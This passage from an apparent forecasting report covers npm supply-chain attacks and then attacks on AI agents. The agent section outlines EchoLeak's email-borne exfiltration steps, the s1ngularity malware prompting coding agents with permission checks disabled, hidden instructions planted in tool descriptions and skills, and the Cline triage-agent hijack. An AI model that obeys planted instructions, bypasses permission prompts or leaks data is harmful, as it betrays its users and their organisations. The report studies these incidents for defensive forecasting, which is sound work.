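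A publishing token is a long password that lets a program publish packages without a person logging in. Many developers stored tokens in their build systems, where worms could find them. In September 2025, GitHub planned to limit these tokens to seven days. With trusted publishing, developers don't have to store a token, because npm accepts releases from a particular automated process, which receives a new credential each time. The Python registry PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, more than two years before npm did. GitHub originally planned to let developers adopt it at their own pace, but after Shai-Hulud it urged everyone to switch.

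A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. With staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it, so a stolen token alone can't release it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026).

Waiting before installing a new version helps because researchers now detect attacks quickly. GitHub says that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, waits three days before suggesting a new version but proposes security fixes immediately. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the ua-parser-js, ChainDrop and TanStack attacks, but not the event-stream attack. The method also depends on somebody examining new versions while everyone else waits.

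npm's new scanning covers part of that work. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes a delay of typically five minutes, during which npm can release a package, block it or hold it for a person to review. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but doubted that it would catch enough, because GitHub's existing scanners were leaving hundreds of malicious packages available each day. The four packages that Woollacott describes got through the new scanning with a payload that researchers had known since May. Stricter scanning has a cost, though. GitHub calculates that wrongly flagging even 1 percent of packages would disrupt hundreds of honest releases a day.

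InfoQ (2026) points out that npm applies only the moderate protections automatically, while developers must opt in to the strongest, staged and trusted publishing. By the standard used for these forecasts, neither is yet a defensive norm. A planned change to tokens would come closer. GitHub expects tokens that skip two-factor login to lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027, though they will still be able to queue a version for a person to approve (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

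### Attacks that got past provenance

Missing provenance sometimes works well as a warning sign. When attackers compromised the package axios in March 2026, they published the malicious version with a stolen token, and its lack of a provenance record revealed the attack. Several later attackers avoided leaving this sign by making a project's own release system publish the malware.

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the attacker proposed a code change. An automatic check ran the attacker's code with too much access, which let it contaminate files that the release system later reused. When the release system ran, the attacker's code took the system's temporary publishing credential from memory. The malicious packages therefore had genuine provenance records that named the right project and build system.

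devtake calls this the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid provenance at Build Level 3, a grade that requires builds to be isolated from each other. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the grades, disagrees. It accepts that the signatures were valid, but argues that the build system didn't meet Level 3, because one build could contaminate another. npm's own provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA also points out that the release runs ended in failure, so an alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. In June GitHub restricted the shared files that had made the attack possible.

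Better isolation wouldn't have stopped ChainDrop. The attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and put the malware into the official source code, so the release system built it as intended. Likhith points out that provenance shows which version of the source code was built, but not whether anyone authorised it. The first 11 packages all had valid provenance records. The worm then used stolen credentials to spread to the other 433, and Microsoft found that it checked whether the stolen tokens could bypass two-factor login. The change planned for January 2027 might therefore have prevented much of the spread, but not the initial compromise.

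A similar attack followed on August 28, when someone published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The malicious version of Tensorlake, which is used to run AI agents and has about 12,000 weekly downloads, also had valid provenance. Trent reports that researchers flagged it within minutes on October 8, but it remained available for a few hours, according to Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026).

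Trusted publishing itself also had a flaw. npm identified a project by its repository's name instead of its permanent ID number, so someone who took over an old name might have been able to publish the package (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after the security company Bloom reported it.

Blocking install scripts may already have led attackers to switch methods. On July 14, 2026, six days after the release of npm version 12, Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of the AsyncAPI packages in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded a package, not when npm installed it. Version 12 doesn't prevent this kind of attack. But one attack so soon after the release isn't enough evidence that the new default caused the change, and ChainDrop used install scripts three weeks later.

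### The dates and the lags

| Milestone | Date for npm packages | Years after release |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2010 | – |
| Wide use | November 2011 (included with Node.js) | 2 |
| First demonstration | January 2016 (Saccone's worm) | 6 |
| First administrator control | By March 2016 (setting to turn scripts off) | At most 6 |
| First attack in the wild | By July 2017 (crossenv) | At most 7.5 |
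| First attack for profit | By October 2018 (event-stream) | At most 9 |
| First mass event | By November 2018 (event-stream) | At most 9 |
| First warning | By June 2026 (npm 11.16) | At most 16.5 |
| Default block | July 2026 (install scripts) | 16.5 |
| Removal | Not yet (December 2026) | Nearly 17 |

The crossenv attacker collected data that could include passwords, so the first attack for profit may have happened in 2017. The default block covers only install scripts. Once a program loads a package, the package's code still runs with all the program's permissions, so a default block on that code should be recorded as "not yet".

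npm took at least nine years from the first known attack to block install scripts, but less than ten months from Shai-Hulud. The lag from the takeover of ua-parser-js to compulsory two-factor login for top packages was only a few months. Both changes came soon after an incident that affected many popular packages or threatened to, whereas Saccone's warning and the smaller attacks of 2017 and 2018 had not been enough.

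The nine years don't measure how long it took to develop a fix. The rival tool pnpm, which installs packages from the same registry, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, eight months before Shai-Hulud. It added a default 24-hour waiting period in April 2026, while npm's remained optional.

GitHub can enforce a new publishing rule on everyone at once because every package passes through its registry. But a change to the npm program protects only people who install the new version. When ChainDrop appeared, four weeks after version 12, Microsoft was still advising developers to upgrade.

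## Attacks on AI agents so far

Researchers demonstrated the main attack on AI agents shortly before agents became available to the public. Attackers began targeting agents that could do serious damage more than two years later. Since the summer of 2025, they have planted instructions on web pages, published malicious skills, and taken over coding agents on computers they had already broken into.

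### From a name to working demonstrations

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Riley Goodside had just shown on Twitter that a user could get GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to ignore the instructions its developer had given it. The security company Preamble later said it had reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. In these examples the attacker was still the person typing to the model.

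Greshake and colleagues published the first working examples of indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In one, text hidden on a web page got Microsoft's Bing Chat to coax personal details out of the user. Bing Chat could read pages but do little else. Agents reached the public in March 2023, when the open-source program Auto-GPT came out and OpenAI began releasing plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services.

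The best-known demonstration against a widely used product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions, worded as though they were meant for the employee.
2. Days later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work.
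3. Copilot searches for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
4. Following the instructions, Copilot puts some of the confidential text into the web address of an image.
5. The employee's computer tries to load the image, which sends the text to the attacker.

EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration.

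### Which attack came first

The date of the first attack in the wild depends on what counts as an agent and what counts as an attack.

| Date | What happened | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Twitter users got a company's automated account to post absurd replies | The account could do nothing except post |
| June 2025 | Check Point Research found malware containing text that told AI analysis tools to report it as harmless | The malware looked unfinished, and the text didn't work on the models Check Point tried |
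| July 2025 | Someone added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant, Q, to wipe users' files and cloud storage | Amazon said a formatting error stopped them from running |
| August 2025 | Malware used victims' own coding agents to look for passwords and keys | The malware was already running on the victims' computers |

On a literal reading of the definitions, the Twitter case counts as the first attack. The account belonged to a company that promoted remote jobs. It replied to strangers' tweets, and the strangers made it act against its operator within days of this type of attack being named. But using that date would give a lag of almost zero, and the case provides little evidence about agents that can read files or spend money.

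July 2025 is a better date for the first attack on agents with real powers. The altered version of Amazon Q went out to ordinary users who had not agreed to a test. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security, so the motive is unclear. The payload did nothing, but neither did Concept's, and Concept still counts as the first macro virus attack. A forecaster who counts only attacks that worked would use August 2025, only a month later.

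### Attacks through the victim's own coding agent

On August 26, 2025, in an attack known as s1ngularity, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. An install script checked whether the developer had a coding agent such as Claude Code, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it sent the agent a plain-English prompt to search the computer for wallets, keys and other valuable files, using settings that stopped the agent from asking permission. The malware then posted what it collected in public GitHub repositories under the victims' names.

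The security company Wiz counted 2,180 GitHub accounts and about 7,200 repositories affected by the campaign. Far fewer people had their agents turned against them, because many had no coding agent installed and some agents refused the request.

The s1ngularity malware gave the agent instructions directly, as a user would, so the attack was not indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from a stranger's web page or email. The malware could also have searched for the files itself, and it did collect some credentials without the agent's help. The attackers probably used the agent for convenience. The same plain English request works on computers that are set up differently, and security software is less likely to flag a trusted program opening the files.

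In February 2026, the security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in at least 19 npm packages, most with names resembling those of real tools. Besides stealing credentials, it added a fake tool to the settings of several coding agents. The tool's description contained hidden instructions telling the agent to gather keys and passwords quietly whenever it used the tool. This part of the attack relied on the agent reading planted text, but the attackers needed ordinary malware to plant it. Deleting the npm package would not by itself have removed the fake tool.

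In another case that month, the planted text came first and the malware followed. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort bug reports from strangers. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. About a week after Khan published the finding, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline, apparently using the same method. It installed OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, without the user's permission. Developers downloaded this version of Cline about 4,000 times in eight hours.

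The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the case is still among the most informative on record for forecasters. Only one agent read the planted text, but that agent was closely connected to a publishing system that thousands of people trusted. The case would add one to a count of hijacked agents and up to 4,000 to a count of affected machines.

### Planted text on the web

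Attacks like the one on Cline become known because someone investigates them. To find out how common planted instructions are, researchers have searched copies of the public web.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were articles and lessons about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose, then checked the results by hand.

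Much of what remained was harmless or nearly harmless. As a joke, some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone. Others asked assistants to add context to summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading, presumably to waste their operators' money.

A few pages contained commands to steal data or delete the files on a visitor's computer. Google's researchers thought that most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and that the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. They saw no significant use of the more effective data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

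Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the counts. The increase could have been from 5,000 cases to 6,600, or from 50 to 66, which a handful of people could have caused. A larger version of the archive would probably contain more malicious cases even if they were no more common, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for size. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where people have found prompt injections too. The 32 percent figure is decent evidence that malicious cases did not fall, but weak evidence of how fast they rose.

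#### Who plants the instructions

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the 27,860 matches in groups or one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched. Those pages came from only 285 sites.

Site owners had written about 81 percent of these injections, and visitors leaving comments had written less than 2 percent. More than half of the owners' injections were in the technical information that a server sends with a page, which people don't see in their browsers. Many owners were apparently trying to keep AI companies from copying their content.

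To learn more about what the instructions were for, the researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers. An injection could have several purposes, so the categories overlap:

| Purpose | Injections, out of 15,387 |
|---|---|
| Making the AI system produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
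| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Getting the system to run harmful commands | 157 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The last two rows together make up about 1 percent of the total. A forecaster who used all 15,387 as the number of attacks would overstate the serious ones by a factor of about 90. The other categories are harder to classify. A site owner who makes a scraper return random numbers has made someone else's agent fail its operator, but many people would see that as a legitimate way to protect the site. These cases belong in a separate series, along with the 48 injections that promoted job candidates, the trick in David C's CV example.

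Just 54 templates covered 95 percent of the injections. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found repeated wording in their own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and Acharya's data suggest that site owners may simply have copied many of the templates from each other. The most common template, on 373 sites, is a request for random numbers, and another, found on more than a thousand sites, is a request to repeat a fixed phrase forever.

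#### How often models obey

Planted text does harm only if a model follows it. Khodayari and Acharya ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections from the web. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injection in up to 8 percent of trials. The rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure, which let the model distinguish a heading from a hidden comment.

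These rates come from mostly crude injections against models with no tools. A determined attacker would test the wording first. The models only had to write summaries, so the rates don't measure how often an agent with access to email or a shell would carry out a harmful command.

Some attackers have a clear commercial aim. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a web page it had first seen in December 2025. The page advertised a scam product and carried hidden instructions meant to make AI systems that check advertisements approve the ad. Scammers already pay to get advertisements past human reviewers, so they have a reason to refine this method.

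### Malicious skills

The other way to reach an agent is through the skills its user installs. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026, about three months after Anthropic introduced skills. Automatic checks for suspicious code and wording flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each of these for up to a minute on an isolated computer stocked with fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then examined the 762 separately and agreed that 157 were malicious.

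Most of the 157 skills were built to steal. In 110 of them, the skill had the agent fetch and run a program from the internet without trying to override the agent's other instructions. Another 16 relied on overriding those instructions instead. One of these was an email skill with instructions to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages without telling the user. One attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost word for word and added three lines that uploaded the user's files; the shortest changes like this are the hardest for a reviewer to spot.

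One publisher released 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54 percent. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand and contained the same 26 lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would stay private. Excluding that publisher, malicious skills made up similar shares of the two registries, 0.08 percent of one and 0.07 percent of the other.

The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many people had installed the skills, so the 157 should be counted as attempts and the number of victims recorded as "unknown".

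They also cite GTG-1002 as a case in which attackers used a skill to plant a backdoor, but the count excludes that campaign because the attackers were running the agent themselves.

#### ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, which became very popular in January 2026. At the start of February, the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there and classed 341 as malicious. It linked 335 of them to one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. Koi later counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from 11.9 to 7.7 percent.

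Many of the ClawHavoc skills claimed to need another program and told the user how to install it. That program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. If the user followed the steps by hand, the attacker had deceived a person, much as ClickFix does. If the agent carried out the steps, the case was agent exploitation. The registry's records can't show which happened on each computer.

#### Why the two shares differ 75-fold

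Koi's first figure, 11.9 percent, is about 75 times Liu and colleagues' 0.16 percent. Both can be right, for several reasons.

Liu and colleagues' registries automatically collected skills from public GitHub pages, including many that people had probably written for their own use. Those skills make the total very large but give no one a reason to attack. ClawHub, by contrast, was where OpenClaw users went for skills, and anyone could publish there directly.

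The studies also used different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved while they watched, and they call their figure a lower bound. They later checked 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed. About 2 percent were attacks they had missed, which would add roughly 80 to the total if the sample was typical. Another 93 percent contained code that waited for some condition and did not run during the minute they watched. Such code can be innocent, but even if all of it were malicious, the share of malicious skills would rise only to about 4 percent, a third of Koi's.

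Most of the gap comes from the largest campaigns, as a simple calculation shows:

| | Liu and colleagues | Koi, first count |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious | 157 (0.16%) | 341 (11.9%) |
| From the largest source | 85 | 335 |
| Malicious, without that source | 72 of 98,295 (0.07%) | 6 of 2,522 (0.24%) |

Without the largest source in each, the difference shrinks from 75-fold to about threefold, which the other two reasons could easily explain. ClawHavoc's operators flooded ClawHub in the week before Koi's count, so a researcher looking ten days earlier might have found almost nothing.

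The share of malicious skills in a registry therefore depends mostly on whether a large campaign has recently arrived, which makes it a poor basis for forecasts. The number of separate campaigns, or of publishers behind them, changes less when one attacker uploads hundreds of copies.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation found that they had used one of its own AI tools along the way. Binance's findings, as Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and other reporters relayed them, give this sequence:

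- June: An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloads a tampered developer tool. Binance notices, replaces the computer and resets the engineer's passwords, but the attackers have already learned who works on the team.
- September: Someone posing as a project director offers another engineer a job interview. After several rounds, the engineer downloads a coding test that contains malware.
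- October 20: From that engineer's computer, and with the help of an internal AI tool, the attackers gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- October 29: They use stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they empty five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and then move on to others.

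Some headlines overstated AI's role. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, refers to the first step of the hack. The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement, and got an altered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. No agent had done anything at that point, and the same thing could have happened to someone looking for a photo editor.

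Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, interprets the incident more narrowly in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). Segal sees the participation of the victim's own AI as the new element, and this as the first large incident in which that possibility appeared in the public record. Segal says "None of it required a model" about the other steps: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

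The theft counts as agent exploitation if the tool took actions for the attackers on October 20, such as changing settings or running code on the two developers' machines, but not if they only used it to look up where things were. In the first case, Binance's agent would have acted against Binance, much as the coding agents did in s1ngularity. According to Binance's published account, the tool helped the attackers reach the two computers, which suggests that it took such actions but does not prove it. Nothing in the account indicates indirect prompt injection.

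The case is best recorded as one probable incident of agent exploitation, with the loss listed separately as "$6.3 billion, agent's share unknown". It is the first very large loss in which a hijacked AI tool played a known part. Saying that agent exploitation caused the loss would be an overstatement, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the two developers some other way. They also still needed the stolen credentials and the overly broad permission afterwards.

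The choice matters because a single loss this large dominates the average. If there had been 1,000 other incidents costing $10,000 each, adding Binance would raise the average loss from $10,000 to about $6.3 million. A forecast of losses should be calculated with and without it. Constantin reports that others had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion by November 3, so the net loss is also smaller than the headline figure. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

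### How many agents are exposed

Companies that make agents publish the user figures that suit them, and each figure measures something different.

| Kind of agent | Published figure | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer: Meta's Muse | Over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by October 21, 2026 | How many people still use them |
| Consumer: OpenAI's Dots | Unknown | Open to $20-a-month subscribers only since December 2, 2026 |
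| Workplace: Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million paid seats in January 2026 | How many employees use their seats, and for what |
| Coding: GitHub Copilot | 20 million users by July 2025 | Includes everyone who had ever tried it, many only for code completion |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the Muse figure, which covers the product's first month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). People often set up an account for a new product and then forget it. If between a fifth and a half of those who signed up for Muse kept using it, it would have two to five million active users in those countries. Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), so one Dot may be worth more to an attacker than several coding assistants that only complete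 lines of code.

Adding up the table would count many people twice, and some of the products hardly act on their own. Perhaps 10 to 30 million people are using agents with real powers in late 2026, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess. Growth in the number of skills also suggests growing exposure. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January. These are skills that people could install, and most probably have very few users.

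Attacks on AI agents have had few known victims so far. The s1ngularity campaign affected 2,180 accounts, and developers downloaded the unauthorised Cline version about 4,000 times. Counting each account and download as one victim gives roughly 6,200 in the 16 months from August 2025 to November 2026. Among 10 to 30 million users, that is 0.01 to 0.04 victims per 1,000 users per month. NCSA's surveys found 10 virus infections per 1,000 PCs per month in early 1996, at least 250 times the rate for AI agents.

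That comparison makes agents look safer than they are, because nobody has surveyed their users as NCSA surveyed organisations, and the total leaves out everyone who installed a malicious skill. Exposure was also much lower in 2025 than in late 2026, so dividing by the later figure understates the rate. The rate should be treated as a minimum until someone runs a proper survey.

### The dates

| Milestone | Date for AI agents | Time after release |
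|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 (ChatGPT plug-ins, Auto-GPT) | – |
| Wide use | 2025 (coding agents); 2026 (consumer agents) | About 2 to 3 years |
| First demonstration | February 2023 (Greshake and colleagues) | 1 month before |
| First attack in the wild | July 2025 (Amazon Q); September 2022 if the Twitter account counts | 2 years 4 months |
| First attack for profit | August 2025 (s1ngularity) | 2 years 5 months |
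| First mass event | By February 2026 (Cline); August 2025 on a looser reading | At most 2 years 11 months |

The s1ngularity attackers sought credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, which meets the definition of an attack for profit even though nobody has published what they earned. The campaign reached thousands of accounts, so a forecaster who counts everyone affected can date the first mass event to August 2025. The table uses Cline instead because the attacker needed the hijacked agent to reach the affected machines, while s1ngularity would have spread just as far without agents.

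## Estimating how fast attacks will grow

By February 2026, attacks on agents had reached every milestone, from the first demonstration to the first mass event. To estimate how fast attacks will grow, a forecaster can apply the time lags seen in the older technologies, extend a trend, or model how an attack spreads from one agent to the next. All three methods use simple arithmetic, so a forecaster can easily produce a precise estimate that is badly wrong.

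### Method 1: Carry the lags over

This method treats the lags in the older histories as a small sample and the lag for agents as one more draw from the same distribution. The first mass event provides a test, because its date for agents is now known. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023, when agents reached the public, wanted to predict how long it would be until the first mass event.

| Technology | From release to first mass event | Years | Natural logarithm |
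|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | December 1994 to June 1996 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Browser plug-ins | 1995 to June 2007 | 12 | 2.48 |
| Chrome extensions | January 2010 to March 2012 | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| npm packages | January 2010 to November 2018 | 8.8 | 2.18 |

The forecaster works with logarithms because lags can't be negative and tend to differ by multiples: twelve years is eight times as long as one and a half. The range for the next case, which statisticians call a prediction interval, is

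m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where m is the mean of the logarithms, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. The value of t comes from a standard statistical table, and it is larger when there are few cases. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new case differing from the average, and the 1/n for the average itself being uncertain.

1. The mean of the four logarithms is 1.46, which converts back to 4.3 years.
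2. Their standard deviation is 1.025.
3. For an 80 percent interval with four cases, t is 1.64.
4. The margin is 1.64 × 1.025 × 1.118 = 1.88.
5. The interval runs from e^(1.46 − 1.88) to e^(1.46 + 1.88), or from eight months to 28 years.

The forecaster would therefore have expected the first mass event in mid-2027, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between November 2023 and 2051. It happened by February 2026, 2.9 years after release. That date is inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that it includes almost any reasonable guess.

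A 95 percent interval would have run from 41 days to 165 years. Word could run macros before December 1994, so the true lag for Office is probably longer than the one used here. Leaving Office out for that reason would have widened the 80 percent interval to between 10 months and 45 years. Even with thirty cases that varied as much as these four, the interval would run from about 1 to 17 years, because most of the width comes from differences between the technologies.

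With only two cases, the method gives a range too wide to be useful. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a worm that spreads between agents on an isolated network. The histories contain two comparable lags from which to estimate when attackers will release one. The first Word macro virus in the wild appeared seven months after the first Word macro virus, and Shai-Hulud appeared nine years and eight months after Saccone's npm worm. The central estimate from these lags is 2.4 years, with an 80 percent interval from 12 hours to about 4,200 years.

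#### What the formula leaves out

Several dates in the histories are only the latest possible ones, so some of the true lags probably differ from those in the table. The first known attack through Chrome extensions was also the first mass event, so the lag between those two milestones is zero, which has no logarithm. To use that lag, a forecaster has to find more exact dates or substitute a small number such as one month, and the choice can change the interval a lot.

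The formula also cannot handle an unfinished wait, such as the "more than ten years" for Lotus 1-2-3. A forecaster with several of these cases should use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for such waits.

The histories of Chrome extensions and npm also overlap. Both reached the public in January 2010 and faced many of the same criminals, so together they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

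When a milestone hasn't happened yet, the forecaster has to allow for the time that has already passed. By March 2025, two years after release, agents had not had a mass event. Ruling out lags shorter than two years would have raised the central estimate from 4.3 to 6.7 years after release, but the event came 11 months later. With so few cases, a quiet period is only a weak reason to expect a longer wait.

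### Method 2: Extend a trend

Extending a trend means fitting a curve to past counts and reading off a later value. The curve is usually a straight line, y = a + bt, which adds the same amount every year, or an exponential, y = a·e^(gt), which multiplies by the same factor every year. An exponential has a constant doubling time of ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g.

ICSA's virus surveys can be used to test linear and exponential forecasts. At the start of 1999, a forecaster would have had survey rates of 10, 21 and 32 infections per 1,000 PCs per month for early 1996, 1997 and 1998. The straight line through these rates is 10 + 11t, where t is years after early 1996. The exponential fitted to their logarithms is 10.55·e^(0.58t), which doubles every 14 months.

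| Year | Reported rate | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 80 or 88 | 43 | 60 |
| 2000 | 91 | 54 | 108 |
| 2001 | 103 | 65 | 193 |
| 2002 | 105 | 76 | 346 |
| 2003 | 108 | 87 | 618 |
| 2004 | 116 | 98 | 1,106 |

The table uses the separate figures for 2001 and 2002 because the rate of 113 that IT World Canada reported is an average over an 18-month survey period.

Both curves were much too low for 1999. The exponential was too high for every later year, and by 2004 it predicted more infections per month than there were computers. The straight line was only 16 percent too low in 2004, but that was partly luck, because the real rate jumped and then levelled off.

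ESJ reported in January 1999 that annual growth had slowed from 109 percent to 48 percent, so a careful forecaster might have expected it to keep slowing. Instead, it rose to at least 150 percent because more viruses were spreading by email, which was faster than floppy disks. According to ZDNet, email accounted for 32 percent of infections in 1998 and more than half in 1999, while the share from floppy disks fell from two thirds to 39 percent.

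Two more years of data would not have improved the forecast. An exponential fitted to all five rates from 1996 to 2000 predicts about 1,090 for 2004, almost the same as before. In October 2000, ICSA's Larry Bridwell said that incidents per 1,000 machines were "effectively doubling every year" (Featherly, 2000, *Virus Threat's Bad And Getting Worse*). That was roughly right over the four years, but in the most recent year the rate had risen by only 14 percent.

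Forecasters have also underestimated growth. After the 1996 survey, when macro viruses had just arrived, Peter Tippett, then at NCSA, said of the virus problem, "We thought it was leveling off" (*Costly Computer Gremlins Sneak Back*, The Christian Science Monitor).

#### Too few points

The Christian Science Monitor also gives a rate for April 1995 of 1.5 viruses per 1,000 PCs per month. Adding it to the three figures in the example leaves the straight line's forecast for 1999 at 43 but raises the exponential's from 60 to 126. An exponential depends on ratios, so a small and uncertain number at the start, when few people were counting, can affect the forecast more than all the later numbers. If the forecaster had used the rate of 33 from NCSA's summary for 1997 instead of 21, growth would have seemed to stop in 1998.

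Kephart and White ran a similar test on their own records, in answer to the exponential forecasts of their day. They fitted an exponential with a doubling time of 4.7 months to the first three quarters of 1990, and it matched very well. It predicted that incidents would increase ninefold by the last quarter of 1991, but they increased only 2.5-fold. Successive estimates of the doubling time also rose, from 1.8 months for the year to June 1990, to four or five months for the first three quarters of 1990, to 12 months for 1991, which is a sign that growth wasn't exponential.

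Two data points can't show whether growth is exponential, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two. Solomon, in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, complained that press reports of viruses doubling every two or three months were based on two shaky numbers: an estimate of the current total and a rather arbitrary date when only one copy of one virus supposedly existed.

#### Two doubling times for attacks on agents

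The published trends for indirect prompt injection have two data points each. Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in its web archive in February 2026 than in November 2025, which implies a doubling time of 3 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.32, or about 7.5 months. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a roughly fivefold rise in detections of longer malicious payloads between March and May 2026. Check Point Research considers these payloads more typical of attacks through content and agents. Their detections had a doubling time of 2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5 months, or about 26 days.

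Google's trend implies 7.7 times as many cases in December 2027 as in February 2026 if growth is exponential, and 2.8 times as many if it is linear. Check Point Research's trend implies an increase of more than four million times between May 2026 and December 2027. This is impossible because the payloads already made up almost 1 percent of the prompts it observed in May. At the same pace, they would reach 100 percent in November 2026.

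Some of the gap may be real, since the two periods don't overlap and attackers may have become more active in the spring. But the counts also measure different things. Google counts planted text in an archive of web pages, where a page counts once no matter how many agents read it. Check Point Research counts prompts, so a single campaign that reaches 10,000 users could add as many as 10,000 detections. Better detection would also raise this count, even if attackers changed nothing.

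ICSA's surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. At the growth rates from 2003 to 2004, virus encounters would double in about a year, while infections would take nearly ten years. The size of the increase in encounters is also uncertain, because The Sydney Morning Herald's *Virus attacks up 50% in 2004* (2005) reports a rise of 50 percent, but the published rates of 201 and 392 imply 95 percent.

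The period a survey covers can matter just as much. Featherly reports that ICSA's 2000 survey found about 14 encounters per 1,000 machines per month over 1998, 1999 and early 2000. The rates for January and February alone were 32 in 1998, 80 in 1999 and 91 in 2000. Respondents had probably forgotten most of what happened in the months before.

Published growth rates sometimes use the wrong units. Datamation reported that infections grew by 12 percent a year from 1996 to 2000, which would have raised the rate only from 10 to 16 per 1,000 machines. IT World Canada had put the growth at about 12 encounters per 1,000 machines each year, so Datamation probably mistakenly gave that increase as a percentage.

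A forecaster should therefore choose the count that matches the question before choosing a curve. Neither published trend is enough on its own to forecast the number of victims, because both count attempts. Without better data, Google's slower trend is safer for short projections, since its count can't rise just because one campaign reached more people.

### Method 3: Model the spread

A curve fitted to past counts can't predict when growth will slow. A model of how infections spread can, at least for attacks that pass from one machine or agent to another. In the basic version, which Kephart and White adapted from the study of disease, every computer is either infected or not. White and colleagues describe two rates. The birth rate, β, is how often an infected computer passes the virus to another one, and the death rate, δ, is how often someone finds an infected computer and cleans it. If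 i is the infected share of all computers, it changes at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

The first term is new infections. It includes (1 − i) because reaching a computer that already has the virus doesn't add an infection. The second term is computers that people have cleaned, which can catch the virus again.

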